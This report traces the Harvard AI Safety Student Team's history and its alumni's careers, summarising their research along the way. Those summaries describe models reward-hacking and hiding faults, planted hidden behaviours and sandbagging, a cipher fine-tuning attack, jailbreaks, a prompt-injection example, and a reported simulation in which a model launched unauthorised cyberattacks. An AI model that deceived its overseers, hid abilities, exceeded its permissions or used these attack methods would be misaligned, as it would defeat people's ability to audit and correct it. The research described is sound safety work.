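# Alumni of the Harvard AI Safety Student Team and their later careers

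## The group, its aims and who counts as an alumnus

The AI Safety Student Team at Harvard (AISST) is a group of undergraduate and graduate students who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and research ways to reduce them. AI safety includes technical research on making AI systems behave as their makers intend (called alignment) and policy work on how governments and companies should oversee these systems. Xander Davies founded the group in spring 2022 as a Harvard undergraduate, after starting machine learning research and encountering arguments that powerful AI might be dangerous. In March 2023, he told The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, that the group was an attempt to create the intellectual community he had lacked when he first became interested in the subject.

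The group was first called the Harvard AI Safety Team, or HAIST. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023), a foundation's notice of a grant from November of that year, uses the old name, while Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024), a profile of one member from March 2024, uses the new one. The group therefore probably changed its name that winter, though it may have done so earlier if the foundation was still using the old name. At the time of the profile, a philanthropic donor was paying for the group's office in Harvard Square, but Harvard had not yet recognized the group as an official student organization.

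### Aims and programs

The founders wanted to encourage Harvard undergraduates to take up careers in technical AI safety. They pictured the group's programs as a funnel into safety research. Newcomers would start with an introductory reading course. Those who stayed interested would get intensive training in machine learning engineering, then work on a research project alone or in teams of two or three, probably with a doctoral student as adviser. Because research jobs require different skills and credentials, the founders meant to aim each program at a particular kind of job.

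In the first semester, members met once a week for two hours over dinner, spent about half the time silently reading papers, and discussed them for the rest. The rough filter for admission was "considering career in alignment". The founders liked it because it selected people who took the topic seriously, even if some knew far more than others.

The admission filter makes it harder to judge the group's effect on later careers. Under the terms of admission, a 2022 member who now works on alignment was already considering such work when they joined. Considering a career is far from having one, and the group may well have persuaded undecided members or led them to start sooner. But it can hardly be credited with giving them the idea, unless one also counts the semester of outreach about existential risk that preceded the group at Harvard.

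The aims have since widened. AISST's *Our Mission* gives the group's purpose as reducing catastrophic risks from AI through research, education and "capacity building", without singling out undergraduates or careers. By September 2025 the group had law and policy students as well as technical ones, according to *Get Involved @ BKC* (2025), a handout from the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research center on the internet and society. Alumni backgrounds therefore vary by year. Most of the early recruits were technically minded students, whereas a recent member may be a law student interested in regulation.

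The introductory fellowship, an unpaid weekly reading course, reaches more people than any of the group's other programs. In autumn 2022 the group ran it jointly with its sister group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). The organizers adapted a curriculum by Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, and extended it from seven meetings of an hour and a half to ten of two hours so that participants could do all the reading during the meetings. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, a December 2022 post, describes the results and is the fullest account of the group's early work. The technical course now runs for eight weeks. Its topics include forecasts of AI progress, the training of language models and research into the inner workings of neural networks, according to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, the page that invited applications for spring 2026. A separate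 course covers policy. The group offered both courses in summer 2025, as it announced in *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*.

Besides the courses, the group joins MAIA for weekend workshops away from campus, where students meet people who work in the field. *Workshops and Events Lead*, a 2026 job notice from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), the nonprofit that supports both student groups, lists five workshops per academic year, each with about 40 participants and 10 guests. Full members also get a weekly meeting, 24-hour access to the office, and introductions to safety organizations.

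### How many people

Several counts of the group and its courses exist, from different dates and on different terms.

| Date | Count | Whom it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | More than 15 | Active members | The founders |
| December 2022 | Over 230 applied, about 130 enrolled, about 60 still attended | Joint Harvard and MIT introductory fellowship | *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* |
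| March 2023 | 35, plus roughly 50 fellows | Harvard and MIT students | The Harvard Crimson |
| March 2024 | Some 60 | Undergraduate and graduate students in research and reading groups | Harvard Magazine |
| Probably spring 2025 | Around 95 | Members from six Harvard schools | AISST |
| Spring 2026 page | Over 100 applicants a semester, around half accepted | Introductory technical fellowship | AISST |

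The membership figures show growth, but they are not directly comparable because the 35 members counted in March 2023 included MIT students, while the later count of 95 did not. The figure of 95 comes from a membership application with an April deadline and no year. The application mentions the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that had that name from late 2023 until June 2025, so the year is most likely 2024 or 2025. Of the two, 2025 fits better with Harvard Magazine's count of about 60 people in March 2024.

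Of the 130 or so people who enrolled in the fellowship in autumn 2022, fewer than half were still attending by December. The organizers blamed much of the drop on the MIT side, where the course started later and had no office to meet in. The claim of a hundred applicants a semester appears on a page for spring 2026, but the page's list of past courses stops at autumn 2023, so the estimate may be just as old. AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* uses nearly the same wording for the policy course, giving over 100 applicants with about half accepted.

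If the technical course took in 130 people in its first run and around 50 in each of the next seven semesters, roughly 500 people would have taken it by spring 2026, not counting the summer courses or the policy course. Public sources name only a small part of them.

### Layers of involvement

People have had very different ties to the group. Organizers directed it or ran one of its programs, and the first organizers were the founders, who started it in 2022. Members are people the group admitted to full membership. Applicants now normally complete an introductory fellowship first, and AISST tells them that it has "a high bar". Introductory fellows took the weekly course and may have had nothing to do with the group afterwards. Outside helpers include guest speakers, research mentors, and professionals who came to a retreat for a weekend.

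The distinctions matter because only some of the organizers in the December 2022 post were Harvard undergraduates. Oam Patel, who organized a program that matched 20 students with research mentors, and Naomi Bashkansky, who organized the weekly socials, both belonged to Harvard's class of 2025. But Eric Michaud ran a reading group on the science of deep learning on the MIT side, and Sam Marks, who organized the introductory fellowship, was much further along than a new student. By autumn 2024, Marks had finished a postdoc at Northeastern University and moved to the AI company Anthropic, according to the group's review of its members' summer research (AISST, 2024).

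The people who led the weekly discussions were even more senior. All but one had done research on their group's topic. Most were doctoral students, and others had finished doctorates or worked full-time as researchers. In the comments under the post, one of the organizers added that every facilitator of the introductory fellowship except Davies was a PhD student or worked full-time on AI safety. If one of those facilitators works at an AI company today, the group was at most one step in their career, and in 2022 the students benefited more from the facilitator than the facilitator did from them.

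Not all members were enrolled at Harvard, either. In March 2023 the Crimson quoted Stephen Casper as a member of the group; he was then a graduate student at MIT and had graduated from Harvard in 2021, the year before the group was founded. The members listed in the 2024 review include a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard's engineering school and a computer scientist with a doctorate from the University of Michigan.

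In this report, an alumnus is anyone whom a public source names as a past organizer or member, with or without a Harvard degree. This leaves out guests such as Chris Olah of Anthropic, who took questions from students in autumn 2022 but whose career did not depend on the group. It also leaves out most introductory fellows, because few public sources name them. Organizers appear in newspapers, on websites and as authors of posts, but a student who attended eight dinners and then went into banking leaves no public record of having taken part, so any collection of alumni careers will overrepresent the most committed people.

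### What a pipeline claim asserts

People who support student groups often describe them as a talent pipeline. In *Are we cooked?*, a student's account of a joint Harvard and MIT workshop in March 2026, edwardf8 (2026) writes that such groups are pivotal to the field because they "accelerate talent development and attract people to AI safety research". These are separate effects, and a group could do a lot of one and very little of the other. Attracting people means bringing in students who would otherwise have done something else, while accelerating them means helping students who would have come anyway to arrive sooner or better prepared.

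Either way, the claim is about the difference between what a person did and what they would have done had the group not existed (the counterfactual). This is difficult to establish because nobody can observe the counterfactual directly. Through a selection effect, the group could have the same impressive list of alumni careers without having changed any of them, because it admits people who are likely to end up in the field anyway.

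Suppose a group admits ten students, all of them already considering AI safety, and eight later work in it. If six of the eight would have done so without the group, it changed two careers, although a list of alumni in the field would include all eight. If the group also brought three of those six into the field a year early, that is a real effect too, but it would show only in their start dates, not in a list of their employers.

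Selection and influence can occur together, and at Harvard selection can happen at many points. A student has to hear of the fellowship, apply, be accepted (about half of applicants are), keep coming for eight weeks, apply again for membership, and then volunteer to run something. Enthusiasm and prior skill help at every step. In its 2024 review, the group wrote that many members "come to AISST equipped to contribute", while others learn what they need in its courses.

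Students entering the group's programs are less strongly selected for concern about safety. The organizer who commented on the December 2022 post warned that any AI course draws students who are excited about the technology and care little about safety, and said that many in the group's own research program had been like that. Some of them might otherwise have gone into making AI systems more powerful. The program had a chance to change their minds, but it might also have trained them for that work, so its counterfactual effect could be negative by the group's own aims.

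Individual career histories are the most reliable factual evidence, and are most useful when they show what someone was doing before joining. For example, a person with a safety research job in 2021 cannot owe their entry into the field to a group founded in 2022. The group's own lists cover more people but give less detail about each. The AISST home page shows organizations that members have joined full-time but gives no names or dates, so a reader cannot tell whether an employer hired a first-year fellow or a visiting postdoc.

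Members' own accounts come closest to showing what they would have done without the group, since they can say what they had been planning. Gabriel Wu told Harvard Magazine that he had expected to go into academia when Bashkansky argued to him that people with their abilities had a duty to do otherwise. By March 2024 Wu directed the group and planned a career in AI safety. He was already its leader when he gave this account, and people are not very good at judging what they would otherwise have done. The organizers also reported that several participants at each of the two retreats in autumn 2022 said they were significantly more likely to pursue careers in alignment or related work, though these were intentions stated around the end of an intense weekend.

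Counts and comparisons could in principle separate the group's influence from selection, but they need a suitable comparison group. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025 2026* lists METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and a fellowship at Anthropic among the places Georgia Tech members went. This suggests that such destinations are not peculiar to Harvard, but the Georgia Tech members also had a student group, so the comparison cannot show what happens to similar students without one. The applicants whom the Harvard group turned down would be a better comparison, because they were interested enough to apply but did not take the course. The fellowship pages give the approximate number of these applicants but not what they did next.

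## Careers of the founders and organizers

Public information is enough to trace six of the group's early organizers from Harvard to a recent job. One tests AI models for the British government, one helps award research grants, and one works for a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The other three joined AI companies, though one has since left.

### Xander Davies

In March 2023 Davies was the group's founder and director and was a few months from finishing his Harvard degree, according to The Harvard Crimson. He had also helped to start the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. Its December 2022 announcement lists its founders only as Kuhan, Trevor, Xander and Alexandra. The first three match Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Trevor Levin and Davies, who were all organizing for the Harvard and MIT groups at the time. The founders wanted more talented researchers to work on the risks of advanced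 AI, and were already planning a winter course in machine learning engineering.

After Harvard, Davies joined the British government's AI Security Institute, which then prime minister Rishi Sunak announced in November 2023, about half a year after Davies's class graduated. Davies was on its founding team and set up its group for testing safeguards, according to *Xander Davies*, an undated profile from OATML, the Oxford machine learning group where he has been a doctoral student since 2024.

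By May 2026 he led the institute's red team, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The team tests the safeguards that AI companies build into their models and reports flaws so the companies can fix them. It also looks for models that act against their makers' intentions. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute published one such evaluation, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized cyberattacks in simulations.

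The work's impact depends largely on the companies. The institute cannot regulate them, and its researchers do not learn how the leading models were trained. Davies told the newspaper that companies do try to fix what his team finds and report back. He is not a neutral judge of that, but he chose the job over one at a technology company in San Francisco. The institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and according to The Star, many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

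Davies has also worked on defenses. OATML lists a paper he wrote with several others, including Stephen Casper, a fellow member of the Harvard group. They removed text on dangerous subjects from the training data for a set of language models, and found that the models resisted later attempts to put the knowledge back.

### Max Nadeau

Nadeau, also in the class of 2023, was the group's deputy director under Davies. He researched the inner workings of image classifiers and language models, and organized educational and residency programs for people entering AI safety, according to Coefficient Giving's *Max Nadeau*, an undated staff profile. One of the residencies was probably REMIX, an interpretability program at the nonprofit Redwood Research. An organizer commented under *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* that colleagues were busy preparing for REMIX in December 2022.

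In October 2023 Nadeau joined Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. It also supported the group through a $550,000 grant to CBAI for outreach to Harvard students. Open Philanthropy's *Max Nadeau* lists him as a Program Associate for technical AI safety, a role he held from the start or soon after. He is now an Associate Program Officer.

A grantmaker in this field decides which research questions to fund, who can answer them, and how much each project needs. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), a request for proposals that closed that April, Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Single grants would typically run from $50,000 to $5 million. The budget would cover eight projects at the top of that range or 800 at the bottom, so a large part of the decision was whether to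 fund a few new organizations or many small experiments.

The funder listed and ranked 21 research areas. It was especially eager to support some, such as tests of whether AI systems could work together to escape human oversight. Others, including new kinds of model that would be easier to understand, had to meet a higher standard. The funder acknowledged in its request that the list leans toward areas its evaluators already knew and is not meant as an objective ranking. A grantmaker's training can therefore affect which research gets done.

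Applicants first submitted 300 words. The funder aimed to reply within two weeks and invited promising applicants to send a research plan, a timeline and a budget. It could usually decide on a small grant from those documents and a short video call. Larger grants needed more discussion, and anyone proposing to start a new organization faced closer checks. The funder aimed to decide within about two months.

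### Gabriel Wu and the confessions experiment

One of the funder's favored areas was estimating the probability of very rare model behavior. A model might misbehave too rarely for tests to catch, yet still do so regularly once millions of people use it. Wu had worked on this problem before the request came out. In 2024, the year he directed the group, he and Jacob Hilton wrote a paper at the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley on estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models. A leading machine learning conference selected it as a spotlight paper for 2025, according to Wu's list of publications.

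Wu earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science at Harvard. By February 2026 he was on OpenAI's alignment team, training models to follow human instructions more reliably, according to *CAIA Speaker Event* (2026), Caltech's notice for a talk he gave there. He spoke about an attempt to make GPT-5 report its own misbehavior.

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. A model can learn to earn rewards in unwanted ways, such as inventing a plausible fact or writing code that passes a test without doing the job. If one score covers both the quality of an answer and honesty about its faults, the model may score higher by hiding those faults. Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI therefore scored the two separately.

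For part of the training, they rewarded GPT-5's answers in the usual way. For the rest, they let the model answer and then asked for a "confession". According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model had to list the instructions and constraints that applied to its answer, assess how well it had met each one, and point out anything ambiguous. A separate AI judge scored the confession only for accuracy, so the model wasn't penalized for admitting that it had broken a rule and had nothing to gain by denying it. Confessions took up a quarter of the training, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*.

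The team then ran 12 evaluations, including some meant to tempt the model into misbehaving, such as a programming task that nobody could complete. In 11 of the 12, when the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time. Five of the evaluations measured hallucination, the invention of false facts:

| Outcome | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| No hallucination, no confession | 42.2% |
| Hallucination, confessed | 39.2% |
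| No hallucination, but a false confession | 11% |
| Hallucination, not confessed | 2.9% |

The published shares add up to a little over 95%, so figures calculated from them are approximate. When the model hallucinated, it confessed about 93% of the time. False confessions were a bigger problem. Around a fifth of the answers without a hallucination included a confession to one, and someone who acted on every confession would be wrong more than one time in five.

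A model cannot confess to something it does not recognize as wrong, and more training may not fix this. According to the newsletter, every time the researchers saw GPT-5 fail to report a violation, the cause was confusion rather than deliberate concealment. That is reassuring about GPT-5, but it means the experiment never tested the method on a model that was trying to hide something. Wu's talk was to cover whether confessions would work on more seriously misaligned models.

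Developers may also be tempted to misuse the results by punishing a model for what it confesses. This would reward both models that behave well and models that misbehave and lie about it, with no way to tell them apart. For this reason, the OpenAI team used separate examples for confession training and ordinary training.

### Samuel Marks and hidden behaviors

Marks works on a related problem at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, but he came to it from pure mathematics. He finished a Harvard doctorate in May 2023 on p-adic Hodge theory, a branch of number theory, according to his own profile, *Samuel Marks*. In summer 2022, while still a doctoral student, he was one of 31 fellows in the first full-scale round of MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established researchers (MATS's *Sam Marks*). The fellows spent five weeks learning online and eight doing research in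 Berkeley. A few months later, he ran the group's first large introductory fellowship. He took the postdoc at Northeastern after his doctorate and was at Anthropic by autumn 2024.

There he leads a team called Cognitive Oversight. The team aims to judge an AI system by whether the way it arrives at its answers looks suspicious, since the answers themselves may look fine, according to MATS's *Samuel Marks*. An example is detecting a lie that nobody could spot from the text alone.

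To test whether such methods work, researchers need models with hidden behaviors that the researchers already know about. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*, a paper Marks co-authored. They chose 14 worrying behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring one country. They planted each behavior in two ways, and for each way used two methods of training the model not to admit it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, succeeding if any guess was right.

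The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised that to 58% by having a helper model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than the best tools that only varied the prompts, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to detect deception by studying a model's internal processes. Some tools produced good evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them alone but gave the investigator little help, because it used them too rarely or could not distinguish useful evidence from noise.

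Two months later, in April 2026, Marks and others tried getting the models to describe themselves. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one small add-on for several hundred copies of a language model, each with a known planted behavior, that made every copy describe its own behavior. They then attached the add-on to models it had not been trained on. On AuditBench, an investigator with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best method they compared. The earlier paper had reported 58% for its own best tool, which makes the margin less impressive.

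The add-on also missed the most important point in one test. It drew out 16 of the 52 behaviors of a model trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system, but the model never said that it aimed to get high scores. Like GPT-5's confessions, the reports included many false alarms, as models without any of the trained behaviors often claimed to have one. For now, both methods are more useful for showing a human investigator where to look than for determining whether a model is safe.

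### Nikola Jurković

Jurković was deputy director under Wu in 2024. That year they helped survey 326 Harvard undergraduates about how AI was affecting their studies and career plans, AISST reported. According to METR's undated profile *Nikola Jurkovic*, Jurković holds a Harvard degree in Artificial Intelligence and Society and is now on METR's technical staff, running evaluations, studying how AI systems could cause harm and forecasting their progress.

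One of METR's main measures is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that an AI system completes in half its attempts. The result can depend on both the model and the software that lets it run programs and edit files. In February 2026 METR published a note by Jurković on measuring time horizons with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. If a model completed longer tasks with its maker's tool, measurements made with other software would understate what it can do.

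### Bashkansky, Levin and Jeyapragasan

Naomi Bashkansky, who ran the weekly socials in 2022, worked at more organizations than any of the other founders and organizers. She interned at the trading firm Jane Street in summer 2023. In early 2024 she was a research fellow at Constellation, an AI safety center in Berkeley, and that summer she interned at the US AI Safety Institute. She then worked briefly at Anthropic and the research organization RAND before joining OpenAI in January 2025. The employment dates come from a copy of her LinkedIn profile on Icebreaker.

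She worked on safety and alignment there for 18 months, which puts her departure around mid-2026. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reported that she was leaving for Conduit, a startup that aims to let people communicate with AI through their thoughts. The site called her both a founding researcher and a co-founder. Either role is outside AI safety research.

Trevor Levin and Kuhan Jeyapragasan organized the two retreats of autumn 2022, which 85 people attended, and then started CBAI with Davies. Their last confirmed roles date from December 2022. The pattern described below does not include them or the directors who came after Wu, and their careers could change it.

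### Employers, timing and influence on newcomers

Five of the six moved into full-time safety work within about a year of finishing at Harvard. Nadeau joined Open Philanthropy roughly five months after his class graduated, and the institute Davies helped launch opened a month later. Bashkansky started at OpenAI before the rest of her class graduated. Wu and Jurković, both in the class of 2025, were working at OpenAI and METR by February 2026. Marks took longer because he did a postdoc before joining Anthropic, although his postdoctoral research was already meant to help with alignment.

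None of the six has gone into an ordinary university career, though Davies is doing a doctorate alongside his government job. The two largest destinations are OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems are among those Davies and Jurković test. Several of the six had also trained at MATS, the Alignment Research Center or Constellation before these jobs, in addition to their time in the group.

Some of the founders and organizers now help decide who enters the field. Davies, Wu and Marks are all mentors at MATS, according to the program's profiles of them. Marks was a fellow there himself four years ago. He also supervises newcomers at Anthropic, where members of the company's fellowship program led the work on both papers about hidden behaviors.

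Davies's red team accepts expressions of interest from researchers "of all levels of seniority", according to the AI Security Institute's undated *Expression of Interest*. Nadeau's employer funds established researchers, but in its 2025 request it also encouraged people who had barely thought about the topics to apply, and directed those who wanted to change careers to separate funding. A student who joins the Harvard group today could well apply to a program where one of its former leaders is a mentor, or seek a grant from the organization where another works. Later members' careers are therefore not entirely independent evidence of what the group can do, since some may owe part of their start to its former leaders.

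## Where other members went, from the group's own lists

On its home page, AISST displays the logos of organizations where members have taken full-time jobs. A separate set of logos covers organizations that members have "worked with", which could mean anything from a summer internship to a joint paper. AISST cautions that a logo does not imply a current affiliation, and the logos come without names or counts, so they don't show how many members worked at each organization. A single OpenAI logo would cover both Wu, who was working there in February 2026, and Bashkansky, who has left.

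The review of summer 2024 is more useful because it names 16 members. In it, AISST also credited its membership with more than 24 papers and policy works since June 1 of that year. The group wrote the review that autumn, so it could not have left people out because their later careers were unimpressive.

### What the review covers

The 16 members are listed because they published something, and they make up about a quarter of the roughly 60 members Harvard Magazine counted that March. The group said many more members had worked in governance roles that do not focus on publications, so someone who spent the summer in a congressional office would not be on the list.

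The number of papers is also a poor measure of what undergraduates produced. Harvard College students and 2024 graduates contributed to 11 of the 25 works the review describes. The other 14 came from more senior members such as Marks, who had a part in five and was already at Anthropic. Claudio Mayrink Verdun, then a postdoc, also had a part in five, but three of those were about MRI scans and one about fair representation in image search.

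Undergraduates were prominent in policy. Carson Ezell, class of 2025, was a first author of a paper on how outsiders should audit AI systems. Developers usually only let auditors send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Ezell and the other authors argued that to judge whether a system is safe, auditors also need access to its internal workings and information about its training.

Ezell and Cole Salvador, class of 2026, wrote about whether a regulator should have to approve advanced AI systems, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor of government, concluded that the idea had wide support but was far from realistic. Salvador described a scheme in which large projects would need permission both to develop and to deploy a system, and discussed the main obstacles.

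### The tally by destination

Marks, Wu and Jurković are three of the 16 people listed. The table shows where the other 13 went. One of them, Oam Patel, also ran the group's mentoring program in 2022.

| Destination | Members | Who, and the date of the source |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 2 | Rowan Wang, Anthropic (April 2026); Eddie Zhang, OpenAI (undated, 2025 or later) |
| Government | 1 | Benjamin Edelman, Center for AI Standards and Innovation (December 2025) |
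| Graduate study | 1 | Luke Bailey, Stanford (undated, probably 2024–25) |
| Safety nonprofits | 0 | |
| Other work | 0 | |
| Not researched | 9 | |

The tally leaves out the later careers of the nine people marked "not researched", who may well still be in the field. Ezell co-wrote a 2025 paper on analyzing incidents involving AI agents, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites, but the paper doesn't establish what job Ezell holds. All four members with a known destination work on AI safety or security, so the share of the 13 who do could be anywhere from 31%, if all nine others have left the field, to 100%, if none has.

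The roster was also only partly a prediction, because Bailey had already started at Stanford, Zhang was at OpenAI, and Edelman had a government fellowship lined up when the group published it. Only Wang's job at Anthropic appears to have come later.

By autumn 2024, six of the 13 were doctoral students, had finished doctorates or held postdocs, though one of them, Bailey, had graduated from Harvard College only that year. Another six were Harvard undergraduates or had just graduated. The review gives no background for the remaining member, Logan Smith. It also doesn't record when people joined, but Edelman was probably already a doctoral student when he did, because he finished his Harvard doctorate in 2024, only two years after the group began.

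None of the four went to a safety nonprofit. The 2024 review lists nobody at Redwood Research, although AISST says Redwood researchers have met members at its joint workshops with MAIA. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood also wrote a paper with Wang and Marks in 2025. There is no evidence that any named member joined Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

### Rowan Wang

Wang is in Harvard's class of 2027 and had co-written three papers by the start of sophomore year. The *Wang, Rowan* entry in ML Anthology, a database of machine learning papers, lists a 2024 workshop paper on stopping a model from reproducing text it has memorized. Patel was the only co-author, so at least two members were doing research together.

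The other two papers were about safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around the refusal by rewording the request. In a project on "circuit breakers", Wang and others trained a model to shift its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) in a harmless direction when they start to resemble those behind harmful text. Since this depends on what the model is about to write and not on how the user asked, it can also work against attacks that the designers did not foresee.

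Anyone can also download a publicly released model and retrain it until the safeguards are gone. Wang's third paper describes an attempt to make safeguards survive this retraining. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, co-wrote both papers on safeguards. Wang therefore had research contacts outside the group within about a year of arriving at Harvard.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues listed Wang at Anthropic in October 2025, as did Shenoy and colleagues in April 2026. A member of the class of 2027 would normally still have been a student on both dates, so Wang may have taken leave, left Harvard, or combined the job with a degree.

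Marks was also an author of both papers. The October paper was about giving models false beliefs. Researchers can write many documents that treat a false claim as true and train a model on them, but the model might only learn to repeat the claim. Slocum and colleagues developed ways to measure how deeply a model believes it. They found that training on such documents often, but not always, produced genuine belief, while putting the claim in a prompt or directly editing the model's internals did not. This matters for tests like AuditBench, which used the same kind of document to plant some of its hidden behaviors, because a method that finds a shallow planted belief may not find a real one.

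Wang is the last author of the April paper, which introduced the add-on that makes models describe what they have learned. One of its tests involved the problem from Wang's earlier work, in which someone retrains a model to remove its safeguards. When a company lets customers train a model further on their own data, an attacker can use harmless text to teach the model a cipher, then train it on encrypted harmful requests and answers. The company sees nothing obviously harmful in the training data, and the model still behaves normally when people write to it in plain English.

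Shenoy and colleagues built nine models in this way and attached the add-on, which had never been trained on encrypted text. A second program turned each model's answers into five guesses about its hidden behavior. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs, and the method succeeded at least once on seven of the nine models. The models described their willingness to answer harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher, so an auditor would learn that something was wrong without finding out how to trigger it.

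They also tested two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to hide their abilities. Ten detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably in an earlier exercise. With the add-on, 33% of the two models' answers included a claim to be hiding abilities, compared with 15.8% of answers from models that were not hiding any. A single claim is therefore weak evidence, and an auditor would need many answers to tell the two kinds of model apart.

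The method may work better on larger models. With the add-on, a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) gave a correct description 37.7% of the time on behaviors similar to those used in training, and one with 14 billion did so 77.3% of the time. Without the add-on, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

### Eddie Zhang

Zhang came to AI safety from other parts of computer science. During a first degree at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Zhang worked on computer vision at a startup. Zhang stayed there for a master's degree, wrote a thesis on training more general AI agents, and spent a summer as an intern at Meta working on Facebook posts. Zhang's website lists a "Harvard AI Safety Technical Fellowship" in 2023, almost certainly the group's technical course, which ran three times that year. Zhang began a doctorate at Harvard in September 2023,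 then went on leave to take a safety research job at OpenAI in July 2024. Zhang is the only one of the four known to have interrupted a Harvard degree for safety work.

The website does not explain why Zhang changed direction. The order of events fits the idea that the course prompted the change, but the fellowship Zhang held from Harvard's effective altruism group in 2023 could have had the same effect.

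Zhang was the first author of *Transcendence*, a 2024 paper that Edelman also worked on. They and their colleagues trained a model on chess games by players below a certain skill level, and it learned to play above that level. The model gives each possible move a probability based on what players did in similar positions. The researchers sampled at a low "temperature", which makes the model play its most probable move more often.

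Suppose six in ten weak players find the best move in some position, while the other four each make a different mistake. A model that copied them exactly would play the best move 60% of the time. At a very low temperature, it would play that move almost every time, because no single mistake is common. This fails if most players make the same mistake. Still, developers cannot assume a model will be no better than the people whose work it was trained on.

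At OpenAI, Zhang co-wrote *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which argues that tests of AI models should account for expressions of uncertainty. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of an answer can therefore expect 0.2 points from guessing and none from answering "I don't know". If tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would have an expected score of 0.2 minus 0.8, or −0.6, so "I don't know" would score better.

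Zhang also helped lead a project on who should decide how OpenAI's models behave. The company describes the behavior it wants in a document called the Model Spec. It asked over 1,000 people for their views, turned the answers into guidelines, and revised the document after internal review. In many cases the participants already agreed with the document. According to Zhang, they came from more than 19 countries, an average of around 50 people per country. That is enough to reveal some disagreements but not to represent each country's public, and OpenAI still made the final decisions.

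The project is close to what Zhang wrote about while in the group. One paper in the 2024 review proposed using AI simulations to bring policymakers' decisions closer to what their constituents want.

### Benjamin Edelman

When the group published its review, Edelman was about to join the US AI Safety Institute through TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in government. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Benjamin Edelman (Fed)* (2024), a staff page from the US standards agency that houses the center, listed him as the center's Agent Security Lead by December 2025.

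Edelman's team tracks how vulnerable AI systems are to attacks and promotes more secure ways of building and using them, according to TechCongress' *Ben Edelman*. AI agents can read messages, browse the web and take actions for a user, which gives attackers new ways to misuse them. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a web page telling any agent that reads it to send out the user's files. Edelman's job resembles Davies's in Britain, though Davies's team focuses on the safeguards of particular companies' models.

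Edelman already had a mathematics degree from Princeton and a Harvard doctorate in computer science, and had researched how AI models learn and how machine learning interacts with strategic incentives. The group deserves little credit for his technical ability. It may have influenced his decision to use that ability in government, but neither profile mentions the group.

### Luke Bailey

Bailey took the most academic route of the four, going straight from Harvard to a computer science doctorate at Stanford. On a personal website, Bailey writes about being a first-year student and wanting to make AI models "safer and more robust", so the text dates from the 2024–25 academic year. Stanford and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, each provide part of the funding.

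Bailey is on the roster for a paper on attacks against models that accept both images and text. With access to a model's internals, an attacker can calculate small changes to an image that make the model more likely to obey a harmful request. If the same image also worked on other models, attackers could prepare it on a public model and use it against a commercial one whose internals are secret. The researchers found that such images mostly failed on models other than the one used to make them. This is good news for companies that keep their models private, but attackers can still target public models directly.

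Bailey did research as an undergraduate in a Harvard lab and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research center at the University of California, Berkeley. Bailey left Harvard with bachelor's and master's degrees, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Luke Bailey*. The group was therefore one of several places where Bailey could have developed an interest in safety or the skills to work on it.

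## Did the group change people's careers?

The three alumni who have publicly described how the group affected their careers all think it made a real difference. Their accounts appear in Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post arguing that more people should recruit and train others for the field. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, on the team that funds such programs.

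### What members say

Adam Kaufman, now on the technical staff of Redwood Research, gives the group the most credit. Before college he thought that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be dangerous but would not arrive in his lifetime. He joined the introductory reading course and made most of his close friends there. As language models improved, he came to see the problem as urgent. At a retreat he met Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood. Kaufman then applied to MATS, did the program at Redwood, and took time off school to stay there. He told Bergal that being around people who planned careers in AI safety was "probably necessary" for him to consider one seriously. Without the group, he imagines he would have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do".

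Nadeau had believed since high school that human-level AI was coming, but he did not know anyone was working on making it go well. He called meeting the people at Harvard who did this work "really counterfactual", meaning he might well not have found them otherwise. But part of that community existed before the group. Nadeau learned practical machine learning through Casper, who graduated in 2021, and the founders thanked Nadeau for giving members a guest lecture in the group's first semester.

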